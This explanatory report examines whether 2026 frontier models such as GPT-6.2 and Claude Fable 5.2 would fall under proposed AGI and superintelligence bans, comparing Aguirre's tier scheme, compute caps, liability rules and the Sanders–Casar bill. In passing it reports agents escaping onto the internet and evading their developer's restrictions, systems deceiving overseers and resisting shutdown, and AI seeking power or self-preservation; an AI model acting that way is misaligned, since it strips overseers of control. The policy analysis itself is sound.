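# Whether today's frontier chat models already count as too general for an AGI ban

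## What would an AGI ban forbid, and why ask whether it covers present models?

A ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a law or treaty that forbids building, and usually running, AI systems above some level of ability. AGI loosely means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, and superintelligence means AI that goes far beyond them. In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, with Representative Greg Casar as co-sponsor. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before. Such a law has to define what it forbids. AI companies already sell systems that write software, formalise proofs and run errands, so a definition broad enough to cover the systems its drafters fear may also cover these.

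### Chat models, scaffolds and agents

A frontier chat model is one of the most capable general-purpose language models of its time, offered to the public as an assistant. It is a neural network that a developer trains to continue text, first on a very large body of writing and then on examples and rewards that shape how it answers requests. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several drafts of AI rules use training compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

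On its own, the model takes in text or images and returns an answer. A scaffold is the software around it (tools, memory, prompts, loops) that lets it do more. In a simple scaffold, the software sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model's output specifies a tool and what to do with it. The software carries out that step, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a limit. A language model running in such a loop is an agent, meaning it takes many steps towards a goal without a human prompt for each. The scaffold doesn't change the model's weights or training compute, so a rule based only on training FLOP treats a model that answers one question the same as that model working for a week.

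Anthropic gave a large example in November. Its engineers used Claude Fable 5.2 to coordinate more than 1,000 agents over eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, windows and a login screen, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic picked and described this demonstration itself, so it shows what the arrangement can do on a good run but is weak evidence of how often it works. Ordinary customers can also chat with Fable 5.2.

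Most of the leading products of late 2026 work as both chat models and agents, and which one someone is using may depend only on what they typed. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes a free feature of the Gemini assistant that handles everyday chores in six countries and, in the United States, can also make phone calls and payments for the user. ChatGPT has "dots", always-on assistants that a user can connect to several computers at once. A dot can click through a program on a second machine and report where it breaks, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026), which puts xAI's Grok Bot and Meta's Muse in the same class.

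At the start of December 2026, the strongest general models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and Google had Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Fable 5.2 took first place from Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a set of benchmark tests into one score, with 65 points, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Astra was three points behind Fable on that index and level with it on the one kept by the research group Epoch AI, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Mowshowitz kept using an older model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most purposes, and in *AI #197* he judged Astra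 more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful.

A product's name may not show which model it runs on. The "GPT-6.2" available to paying users in ordinary ChatGPT conversations since 23 November is a version of Sol that OpenAI tuned for everyday dialogue, according to Mynavi News (*ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化*, 2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A drafter therefore has to decide early whether a ban applies to the weights, to the product with its safeguards, or to the weights together with any scaffold someone might add.

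### Generality, competence and autonomy

Some proposals describe the forbidden system by its competence, autonomy and generality, and a machine can be strong in one of these but weak in another. Competence is how well a system does its tasks compared with people. A chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else. Autonomy is how far a system can carry out many-step work with real effects without human direction or approval. A self-driving car steers and brakes on public roads without anyone confirming each action, but it cannot draft a letter. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, including tasks it was not specifically trained for. A plain chat assistant can explain a tenancy agreement, correct a spreadsheet formula and suggest a dinner from what is in the fridge, but it has little autonomy because it waits for a new message after each reply.

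Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a ban that would cover only systems high in autonomy, generality and competence at once. The chess program and the car fall outside this definition because they are too narrow. The chat assistant of a few years ago fell outside it mainly because it did so little unprompted, but a scaffold supplies some of the autonomy it lacked.

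"High" also needs a point of comparison. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre points out that people differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work, so there is no single "human level", and that AI may be far above people at one task and well below them at another. At nearly every task, the same model may be more competent than the average adult but less competent than a specialist in that task.

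### Two words without agreed definitions

In common use, AGI is roughly on a par with people, and superintelligence is far above them. Beyond that, definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) presents this definition alongside several rivals. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested that the machine should walk into an average American home and make coffee. A chat model with no robot body fails Wozniak's test however well it writes, but other researchers leave physical tasks out of the definition.

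Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the disagreement to values. Intelligence, they argue, is a concept that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does, so anyone who defines it has to choose which abilities matter. If they are right, better tests will not settle what AGI is. A legislature could still define the term in a statute, but it would have to choose openly which abilities matter, because there is no neutral scientific definition to adopt.

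Aguirre's definitions show that the scope of an AGI ban depends on whether it means "full" or "weak" AGI. He defines full AGI as able to do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a standard that, as he notes, no individual person meets. In 2025 he knew of no example. But his table of terms also includes general-purpose AI that works at about the average human level. He gives "weak" AGI as a related term for this category and lists o1 and Claude 3.5, two models from 2024, among the examples. An unqualified ban on "AGI" could therefore cover nothing that existed in 2025, or it could cover models released the year before. The people who build the systems haven't settled the term either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that he personally believes his company has reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether its new model qualified,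 according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

People define superintelligence differently, which makes it a less safe term for a drafter than its higher bar suggests. Aguirre defines it as AI that outperforms the collective expertise of humanity. Sanders has described it as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". Being smarter than any one person is a lower standard than being smarter than everyone together, and the second half of his phrase concerns whether people can still stop the system rather than its ability. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, an article on the news site Common Dreams, describes superintelligence as self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually every domain. Neither Aguirre's definition nor Sanders's phrase includes self-improvement.

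### Ban, pause, licence, liability

Strict AI proposals take different legal forms, and one form can cover a model that another does not. Public debate often treats all of these proposals as bans.

A prohibition makes it unlawful to build or run a system of the described kind, and the developer cannot make it lawful by passing a test or paying a fee. A pause is temporary and normally applies to development. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, by the AI safety researcher Irving (2026), defends a version in which one leading company stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to safety research and product work, and starts training again if its rivals do not follow. Such a pause leaves existing models on sale. OpenAI gave some idea of how this looks in practice in the autumn of 2026, when it briefly stopped training its most capable systems after a series of security incidents and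 resumed once it had cut off the systems' internet access (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). That same autumn it brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT's users.

A licensing rule permits a system only if an authority has approved it or at least has the power to refuse it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined something close to this on 30 November. Under his outline, as summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would assess risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model, independent testers would examine it, and the government would block it if it proved unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei considers a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied the same evening that AI too powerful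 for humans to control must be banned.

A liability rule lets the developer build and sell the model, but the developer has to pay if the model causes harm. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

Claude Fable 5.2 would fare differently under each of these measures. A ban on superintelligence would not affect it unless it met the definition of superintelligence. Under a pause on frontier training, Anthropic could keep selling it but could not train the next version. A licensing authority might have delayed its release, and a liability rule would matter only after something had gone wrong. Sanders wants both an immediate pause on "advanced AI development" and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for the same two measures. Present models may well count as advanced AI without being superintelligent,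 so the claim that such a programme "covers ChatGPT" could be true of the pause but not of the ban.

### The dilemma for a drafter

If a ban's definition covers the models now in use, the ban applies to ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion users according to the Polish outlet Geekweek, in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, and very likely to Google's assistant as well. A legislature could accept that outcome because of the dangers of present models. Geekweek also reported that OpenAI rates the GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT as "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement on its scale of dangerous capabilities. But Sanders speaks of preventing the development of superintelligence, which does not yet exist, so he would need a different justification for a law that took away an assistant used by a billion people.

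If the definition instead exempts present models, the drafter has to say how they differ from what comes next, in words that an inspector or a court can apply. This is hard because developers improve their models in frequent, modest steps. When GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6 in ChatGPT, OpenAI's internal score for following complex instructions rose from 62.5 to 78.1 per cent, and its score for understanding images rose from 47.4 to 71.7 per cent. These are large gains for a few weeks' work, but they don't show where a permitted assistant becomes a forbidden one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 1 December that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). No court could apply that description, which he gave to customers at a trade conference.

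Aguirre grants that his categories are points on continuous scales, but that does not by itself rule out a ban. Legislatures often set limits on continuous scales, such as driving speed and blood alcohol, and those laws work because police can measure both at the roadside. For AI, the candidate measures are training compute, which is easy to count but does not account for scaffolds, and the three properties, which are closer to what people fear but much harder to measure.

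Whether a given ban covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 therefore depends on the ban's exact wording and on what the models can do when tested, both alone and inside a scaffold. We also need to ask how much a change of wording would alter the result.

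## How does a ban based on autonomy, generality and competence work?

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out the fullest proposal based on the three properties. Developers would count and report the compute they use, governments would cap it, courts would hold the makers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, and regulators would sort AI systems into five risk tiers with rules for each. A system that is highly autonomous, general and competent would fall in the fourth tier, where the developer needs official approval. The ban starts above that tier and covers full AGI, superintelligence and models above a fixed amount of compute. A model could therefore meet Aguirre's three-property definition without being banned.

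Aguirre wrote the essay in his own name. According to a note on the Keep the Future Human website, it is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's official position but is not a statement of it. The institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before the essay, contains a version of the same tiers, with several differences that affect which tier a model belongs in.

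### Why the combination is dangerous

Aguirre's main fear is that people would lose control of such a system, and each property adds to the danger. Generality makes a system hard to predict. A chess program may play moves that no grandmaster foresaw, but it will only play chess. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, to produce text, and the model developed many abilities that nobody had planned. Autonomy means that no person checks each step before it takes effect. Competence makes the system more likely to succeed, even against people trying to stop it.

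Aguirre also uses an older argument that a capable agent has a reason to pursue money, computing power and staying switched on, whatever its user asked for, because these are useful for almost any purpose. He compares such an agent to a company that starts out seeking profit and ends up also seeking political influence and hiding the harm its products do. A system that only answers questions has few ways to act on such aims, and a narrow system has little ability to pursue them outside its task.

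The combination of autonomy, generality and competence also matters for whether software can replace workers. Most jobs done at a computer involve many kinds of task, and a good employee handles them without close supervision. Only software with all three properties could take over the whole job, which in Aguirre's view is the real reason companies want to build AGI. He expects this to concentrate wealth and power in a few firms, and he thinks the damage would be severe even if the systems obeyed their owners perfectly.

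Aguirre argues that removing any one of the three properties makes the risk more like those that governments already handle. If a highly capable general system lacks autonomy, a person has to read its advice and decide whether to act on it. A self-driving car lacks generality, so it can kill, but only in ways that road-safety regulators know how to study. A general assistant with modest competence may book the wrong flight, but it is unlikely to outwit its owner. Aguirre likens such systems to a chainsaw, which needs care, rather than a pet tiger, but he does not call them safe.

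The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous could get what they need from an expert system that is neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre acknowledges this in a footnote, suggesting that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He treats the number of properties a system has as a default that some dangerous uses can override.

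### The three tests

An appendix to the essay gives a short test for each property, with examples that pass and examples that fail.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, "without significant human oversight or intervention". Self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots meet this test, but GPT-4 and image classifiers do not. The test also covers a system that "can easily be made to" do these things, so a developer could not avoid it just by selling a model without tools if someone else could easily build them around the model.

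Aguirre does not define "easily", but his treatment of GPT-4 suggests what he means. His essay lists GPT-4 as failing on autonomy, yet it also mentions AutoGPT, a scaffold that programmers had built around GPT-4 soon after its release. The likeliest explanation is that the modified system must complete tasks, not just start them. He writes elsewhere that the general models of the time had mostly remained assistants because they lacked the skill for complex actions, and he illustrates this with a calculation. If a task has 20 steps and each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. Autonomy in this sense depends partly on competence, so a better model in an unchanged scaffold can qualify as autonomous.

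To pass the generality test, a system must have a wide scope of application, succeed at tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and have a significant ability to learn new tasks. GPT-4 passes, as does MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and dozens of video games without being given the rules. AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins), self-driving vehicles and image generators fail. GPT-4's weights stay fixed while people use it, so if it passes, "learning" must include picking up a task from instructions and examples in a conversation. A model can therefore be strongly general under Aguirre's test without lasting memory or continual learning, which he counts among the abilities that AI still lacked in 2025.

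To pass on competence, which Aguirre calls intelligence, a system has to match human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do so "across a broad range of tasks", though it can have serious gaps and still pass. Aguirre does not say how many fields make a "broad range". AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 pass, while GPT-4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri fail. As evidence for o3's pass, he cites its score of 88 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which human experts averaged 70.

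### From RT-0 to RT-4

To place a system, a regulator would count how many of the three tests it passes and then check its compute. If it passes none, it belongs in RT-0 and the developer has no special duties. If it passes one, it belongs in RT-1. The developer can train it freely, but national authorities may want to approve a safety case before release, depending on the risk and intended use. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

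A system that passes two tests belongs in RT-2. The developer must register it with the national authority before training. Before release, the developer needs approval for a safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, and independent auditors must attack the system both from outside and with access to its inner workings. The authorities of every country where people can use the model must give these approvals.

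A system that passes all three tests belongs in RT-3. The national authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. The safety case for release must then guarantee that the risk stays within bounds. It must also show that the system is secure and controllable, has an off switch that nobody can remove, is aligned with human values and resists malicious use.

Under RT-4, nobody may train or release a model that exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation until governments agree internationally to raise the compute limit. The better reading is that this forbids narrow models above the limit too, because Aguirre applies the caps to any AI output in the main text and the Future of Life Institute makes compute the only trigger. The other reading comes from the essay's phrase "any model that also exceeds" one of these figures, where "also" could mean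 that only a system already in RT-3 can move up to RT-4.

The institute's version is stricter in RT-3, where a developer would have to supply a mathematical proof instead of a safety case. The proof would have to show that the system meets its specifications and will never resist being turned off. But the institute's autonomy test is narrower than Aguirre's, because it covers systems that can act without significant oversight and leaves out those that someone could easily adapt to do so.

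The systems that Aguirre uses as examples sort as follows.

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong competence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes | RT-1 |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Not stated | RT-1, or RT-2 if it drives as well as an expert |
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | No | RT-1 |
| MuZero | Not stated | Yes | Yes | RT-2 |
| o3 | Not stated | Yes, by inference | Yes | RT-2, or RT-3 if a scaffold easily makes it autonomous |

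AlphaFold and GPT-4 are easy to classify. AlphaFold is superb at one task but does not act on its own, and GPT-4 could attempt almost any task but fell short of experts. The self-driving car is less clear because Aguirre does not rate its competence. His test is based on the tasks a system does best, and driving is the car's only task, so a car that drives as well as a professional passes and moves up to RT-2.

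The oddest result is that MuZero, a program that plays games, would face stricter rules than GPT-4. It is general and competent by his own examples, which puts it in at least RT-2. It probably goes no higher, because the autonomy test covers actions relevant to the real world and MuZero acts only inside games. Its safety case would be short, since it can hardly cause major harm, but its developer would still have to register it and pay for an audit.

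Aguirre lists o3 only under competence. Its generality can be inferred from his other examples, because o3 is a language model with at least GPT-4's breadth. The Future of Life Institute says outright that o3 is general and places it in Tier 2. Whether o3 is autonomous enough is harder to settle. In his table of AI types, Aguirre suggests that o3 with tools and a scaffold may have "significant but limited autonomy". If that counts as strong autonomy, o3 belonged in RT-3 in early 2025 under his test, since the tools and scaffold were easy to add. Under the institute's test, a regulator could look at o3 as OpenAI sold it and leave it in Tier 2.

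Neither document discusses models newer than o3. The executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* describes the systems of early 2025 as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. Aguirre has since published *Control Inversion*, which argues that people could not control superintelligent agents and would lose power to them. He identifies autonomy as the property that contributes most to AI taking power from people, and he reports that existing systems already deceive their overseers and resist shutdown in some circumstances. But the essay recommends no policy, and its abstract does not assign newer models to tiers.

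### What the plan prohibits and what it only regulates

Aguirre separates development that governments must prohibit from systems they must manage. For a prohibition, he wants definitions "as crisp as possible" and practical ways to check compliance. Rules for managing powerful systems can tolerate grey areas. He doubts that anyone can define AGI crisply, since people will not all agree on whether it exists under any current definition. He therefore uses the three tests, which contain vague words such as "significant" and "broad", to determine which developers need approval, and sets the hard limits as amounts of computation that an inspector can count.

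A model can pass all three tests and still fall far short of full AGI. A general model passes the competence test if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks, and it has strong autonomy if it finishes many-step tasks without significant oversight. Full AGI has to match or beat top experts at essentially all tasks, needs no help, and could run a company. In Aguirre's table of AI types, "partial" AGI sits between full AGI and the "weak" AGI of o1 and Claude 3.5. It does most tasks at expert level, and he thinks a scaffolded o3 may qualify in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. The Keep the Future Human website still listed the same systems in August 2026, with none under full AGI, though an unchanged web page is weak evidence of what Aguirre thinks about newer models.

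He leaves the systems in this gap open to approval because he thinks even autonomous, expert-level AI might be manageable, given that the world already more or less copes with many clever people who have their own plans. But he worries that AI would not stay at that level. Companies would keep competing, and AI as good as human researchers at designing AI would help build its successors, until someone reached superintelligence.

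None of the plan's five tiers has full AGI as its trigger, although Aguirre writes that his provisions would prohibit it. A full AGI trained and run below the compute limits would pass the three tests and so belong in RT-3, where an authority could in principle approve it. Aguirre relies on the safety case, the threat of liability and the compute limits to keep companies from building it. He hopes that liability alone would persuade them to wait until they can make such a system trustworthy and controllable.

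For now, RT-3 might work as a ban on release anyway, because an RT-3 safety case has to show alignment with human values, and Aguirre believes that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably care about what people want. In *Control Inversion*, he sets five conditions for meaningful human control: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The essay applies these conditions to superintelligence, but a regulator could also use them to judge whether people can control an RT-3 system. The institute's demand for a mathematical proof would be even harder to meet, since Aguirre says engineers can so far prove such properties only for quite short programs.

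If a model on sale today passed all three tests, its developer could be asked for evidence that Aguirre thinks no one can yet supply. The model would legally be awaiting approval, but customers would see little difference from a ban. The front page of the Keep the Future Human campaign is stricter than the tiers, saying that systems with high levels of all three properties "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". Under RT-3, a developer could build such a system with an approved plan and would need the guarantee only before release.

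### How the compute caps count

A limit on training FLOP ignores what a scaffold adds. Aguirre partly deals with this by applying his limit of 10²⁷ FLOP to all the computation that went into an output, including preparing the data, training and fine-tuning the model, and running it. If a company uses a large model to produce training material for a small one, the small model's total includes the large one's training. The count goes back through any AI-generated input until it reaches a point where a person made a significant change. Failed training runs that a person examined and threw away do not count.

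As of March 2025, no developer had used enough computation in training to reach the limit. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one-fiftieth of the limit, and that other leading models took up to 10²⁶. Developers would have to report any training above 10²⁵ FLOP. He expects the limit to need lowering as better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. On one image-recognition benchmark, the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained at today's limit with a tenth of the FLOP in about two and a half years. Aguirre accepts that the limit would not be useful for long if the computation needed for the most capable models fell as fast.

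The limit on operating speed addresses a separate problem, which is that a system that thinks thousands of times faster than people is hard to supervise even if each thought is ordinary. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to keep up with human reading and writing, so a cap of 10²⁰ is at least 10,000 times what it needs. By his rough conversion, the cap corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But reasoning models use far more computation for each answer. He estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle of the ARC-AGI benchmark, a test of abstract pattern-finding, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that pace, o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the same as the cap.

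Whether a popular chat service would exceed the speed limit depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre defines the rate by the computation that feeds into successive outputs. Two strangers' conversations do not feed into each other, so they should count separately, but a thousand agents that exchange results should count together. For a single model, however, he suggests using the total speed of the computers that run it as a shortcut. A company that serves millions of people from one data centre could exceed the limit by the shortcut but stay far below it by the definition, so a statute would have to specify which one applies.

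Aguirre proposes using AI chips for enforcement. Only a few companies can make advanced AI hardware, and they could build in locks like those that disable a stolen phone. Large clusters would then need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. In his example of how the plan might start, the United States asks companies to stop training runs above the cap, gives chipmakers about a year to comply with the new rules, and negotiates a treaty with China and other countries that make advanced chips. An international agency could later lower the cap to keep up with better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe.

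### Strict liability and its safe harbours

Licensing takes years to set up, so Aguirre wants legislatures to change liability law first. The law would treat creating or operating a highly general, capable and autonomous AI system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that American courts already apply to work with explosives. The developer would be strictly liable. Liability would be joint and several, so an injured person could claim the full amount from any company in the chain, such as the firm that trained the model or the one that hosts it, and the companies would then divide the costs among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

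A developer could get back to ordinary liability, under which the injured person has to prove fault, by qualifying for a safe harbour. Aguirre offers five:

- The developer trained and runs the model well below the compute caps, by a factor of at least ten.
- The system is weak, meaning roughly below expert level at the tasks for which people are supposed to use it.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks.
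- It is passive, with very little ability to act or complete complex tasks without a person directly involved.
- The developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

A system needs to qualify for only one safe harbour. For the compute safe harbour, the developer only has to supply credible estimates. For the others, the developer bears the burden of proof and must make a safety case that an agency or an accredited auditor approves. GPT-4 would have easily qualified for the compute safe harbour, since its training used about a fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP limit.

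The definitions do not quite match those in the tiers. A regulator assigns a model to a tier based on the tasks it does best, but an auditor decides whether it is weak based on the tasks its developer intends it for. A model sold for drafting letters might write them worse than a professional writer but program better than a professional programmer. Its developer could then claim that it was weak for liability purposes even though it passed the competence test in the tiers. This would give developers an incentive to describe their products modestly, although a court might not accept such a description if customers openly used the model for programming.

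The safe harbour for passive systems is harder to exploit in this way. The system must stay passive "even under modest modification", which has much the same effect as the words "can easily be made to" in the autonomy test. A chat model that waits for the next message would not qualify if a customer could turn it into an agent by connecting it to standard software.

### Can a general and competent model stay passive?

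Aguirre wants to steer companies away from combining all three properties and towards what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of them or comes with firm guarantees of human control. He admits in a footnote that this is "not as easy as one might like", because improving a system greatly in one property tends to improve it in the others. In particular, he thinks it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

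His forecasts in the same essay support the admission. For each ability that AI lacked in 2025, he estimated how likely it was to reach human level through bigger models alone, through known techniques, or only through new research. He put the chance that known techniques would be enough at 90 per cent for agency, the ability to act in pursuit of goals, and 85 per cent for long-term planning. He also noted that a software wrapper already turns a language model into an agent.

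The footnote creates a problem for the tiers. RT-2 is supposed to include models that are general and expert but passive. If almost any such model is easy to turn into an agent, almost all of them pass Aguirre's autonomy test and belong in RT-3, leaving few in RT-2. The institute's narrower test avoids this problem, but a company could sell a model in Tier 2 and leave its customers to add the scaffold that would have put it in Tier 3.

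Aguirre suggests that developers could keep a model in RT-2 by weakening its ability to plan, or by training it as a pure "oracle" that avoids answering questions about what to do. Either approach would make the product less useful to the customers who now pay for agents. The restriction would also have to withstand tampering, because Aguirre assumes that people will remove any safeguard they can from a model whose weights are widely available. To keep a general, expert-level model in RT-2, a developer would have to show that a competent programmer could not use ordinary tools and a few days' work to turn it into an agent that carries tasks through to completion.

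## What do the other bans drafted so far cover?

Autonomy helps determine a model's tier under Aguirre's plan, but it is not a criterion in most of the other drafts. The main test in the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 is how well a system performs and in how many fields, so a chat model that never acts on its own could meet it. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, relies mainly on a limit on training computation.

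### Two wordings of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's short summary of their planned bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two definitions of artificial superintelligence, one based on general ability and the other on the power to disempower humanity. A system that met either definition would be illegal. Sanders and Casar had changed both definitions by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September, according to their press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

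| Part of the definition | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Ability after changes | Includes systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the level | No such words |
| Power over humanity | Able to "plan and execute" its disempowerment, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Able to "destroy or disempower" it, including by "overthrowing" the federal government |

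The word "match" made the first version a ban on AGI as well as superintelligence, since AGI usually means AI roughly as capable as people. Axios reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill. If Astra was AGI, as Greg Brockman suggested it might be, it would already have met the definition of superintelligence. Even OpenAI's o3, by then more than a year old, might have met it, since Aguirre's competence test has almost the same wording, "across a broad range of tasks", and he lists o3 among the systems that pass.

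The sponsors did not use this standard consistently. In a press release issued the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office described the ban as covering systems that "surpass human intelligence". The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" brought the definition into line with that description.

Suppose a regulator divides mental work into 20 fields, and a model beats the human standard in eight, equals it in seven and falls short in five. Under the first wording, all 15 fields in which the model equals or beats people count, and 15 out of 20 is surely a broad range. Under the second, only the eight in which it beats people count, and the model is legal because eight is not most of 20.

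The result also depends on which people the regulator compares the model with, which neither wording specifies. If the eight wins were against specialists, the same model might beat an average adult in 18 fields and so be illegal under both wordings. The sponsors' amendment therefore protects a current model only if the human standard is high enough. The first wording also includes the phrase "or tasks", so a developer could break the law because its model did well at many separate tasks, such as summarising contracts and finding errors in code. Under the second, the model would have to be better than people at law or programming as a whole.

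The words "can easily be modified" would have prevented a developer from escaping the ban by holding back part of a model's ability. Anthropic could presumably turn Claude Fable 5.2 into Mythos 5.2 by removing some safeguards, so any ability that Mythos showed would have counted against Fable too. Adding a scaffold also modifies a model in the ordinary sense, so a regulator could have tested a chat model with whatever tools were easy to add. Without the phrase, a developer has a better argument that the regulator must judge the product as sold.

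That argument works only if the phrase is missing from the bill itself as well as from the press release. A court would apply the bill's definitions section, not the sponsors' description of it. A press release can leave out words that have legal effect, and this one probably did so elsewhere. Its account of the power to disempower humanity omits the words "plan and execute", but the Associated Press, which received the bill before anyone else, used them to describe the introduced version in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), carried by the Los Angeles Times.

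### The power to disempower humanity

A system that met the second definition would be illegal even if it were worse than people in most fields. A model that was superb at breaking into computers and manipulating officials but poor at everything else could qualify. The definition depends on what a system is able to do, so prosecutors would not have to show that it had tried to do it.

If the words "plan and execute" are in the bill, this definition sets a demanding test of autonomy without using the word. A chat model that wrote a good plan for a coup could not execute it. An agent with access to computers and money might carry out some of the steps, but it would meet the definition only if it could carry out the whole plan. Without those words, the definition could also cover a tool that people used to destroy or disempower others.

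The sponsors' examples fall far short of taking power from a government, which would be far harder than anything they describe. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. This is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents for days. The first version of the definition also covered systems able to disempower humanity by "undermining" the US government. Dropping that word narrowed the definition, because a disinformation campaign can undermine a government without removing it.

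Another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines artificial superintelligence partly by "long-term autonomous operation" and partly by superhuman cognitive performance, according to a summary on CongressDocket, an unofficial site that tracks legislation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in 2025, and it concerns federal testing of AI systems whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. If a system must meet both criteria, a model that only answers questions is not superintelligent, however good its answers are. The general-ability definition in the Sanders–Casar bill does not require autonomy.

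### Dangerous capabilities short of superintelligence

A current model is more likely to fall under another part of the bill, on what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists avoiding shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

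None of these traits requires a system to be better than people in most fields. If one trait is enough for the bill to cover a system, deception may be the easiest to find. Aguirre reported in *Control Inversion* that existing systems already deceive their overseers in some circumstances. The bill would have to distinguish such deception from the ability to write a false statement, which every chat model has. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or saves new tools for later use arguably modifies its own functions, even though its weights stay the same.

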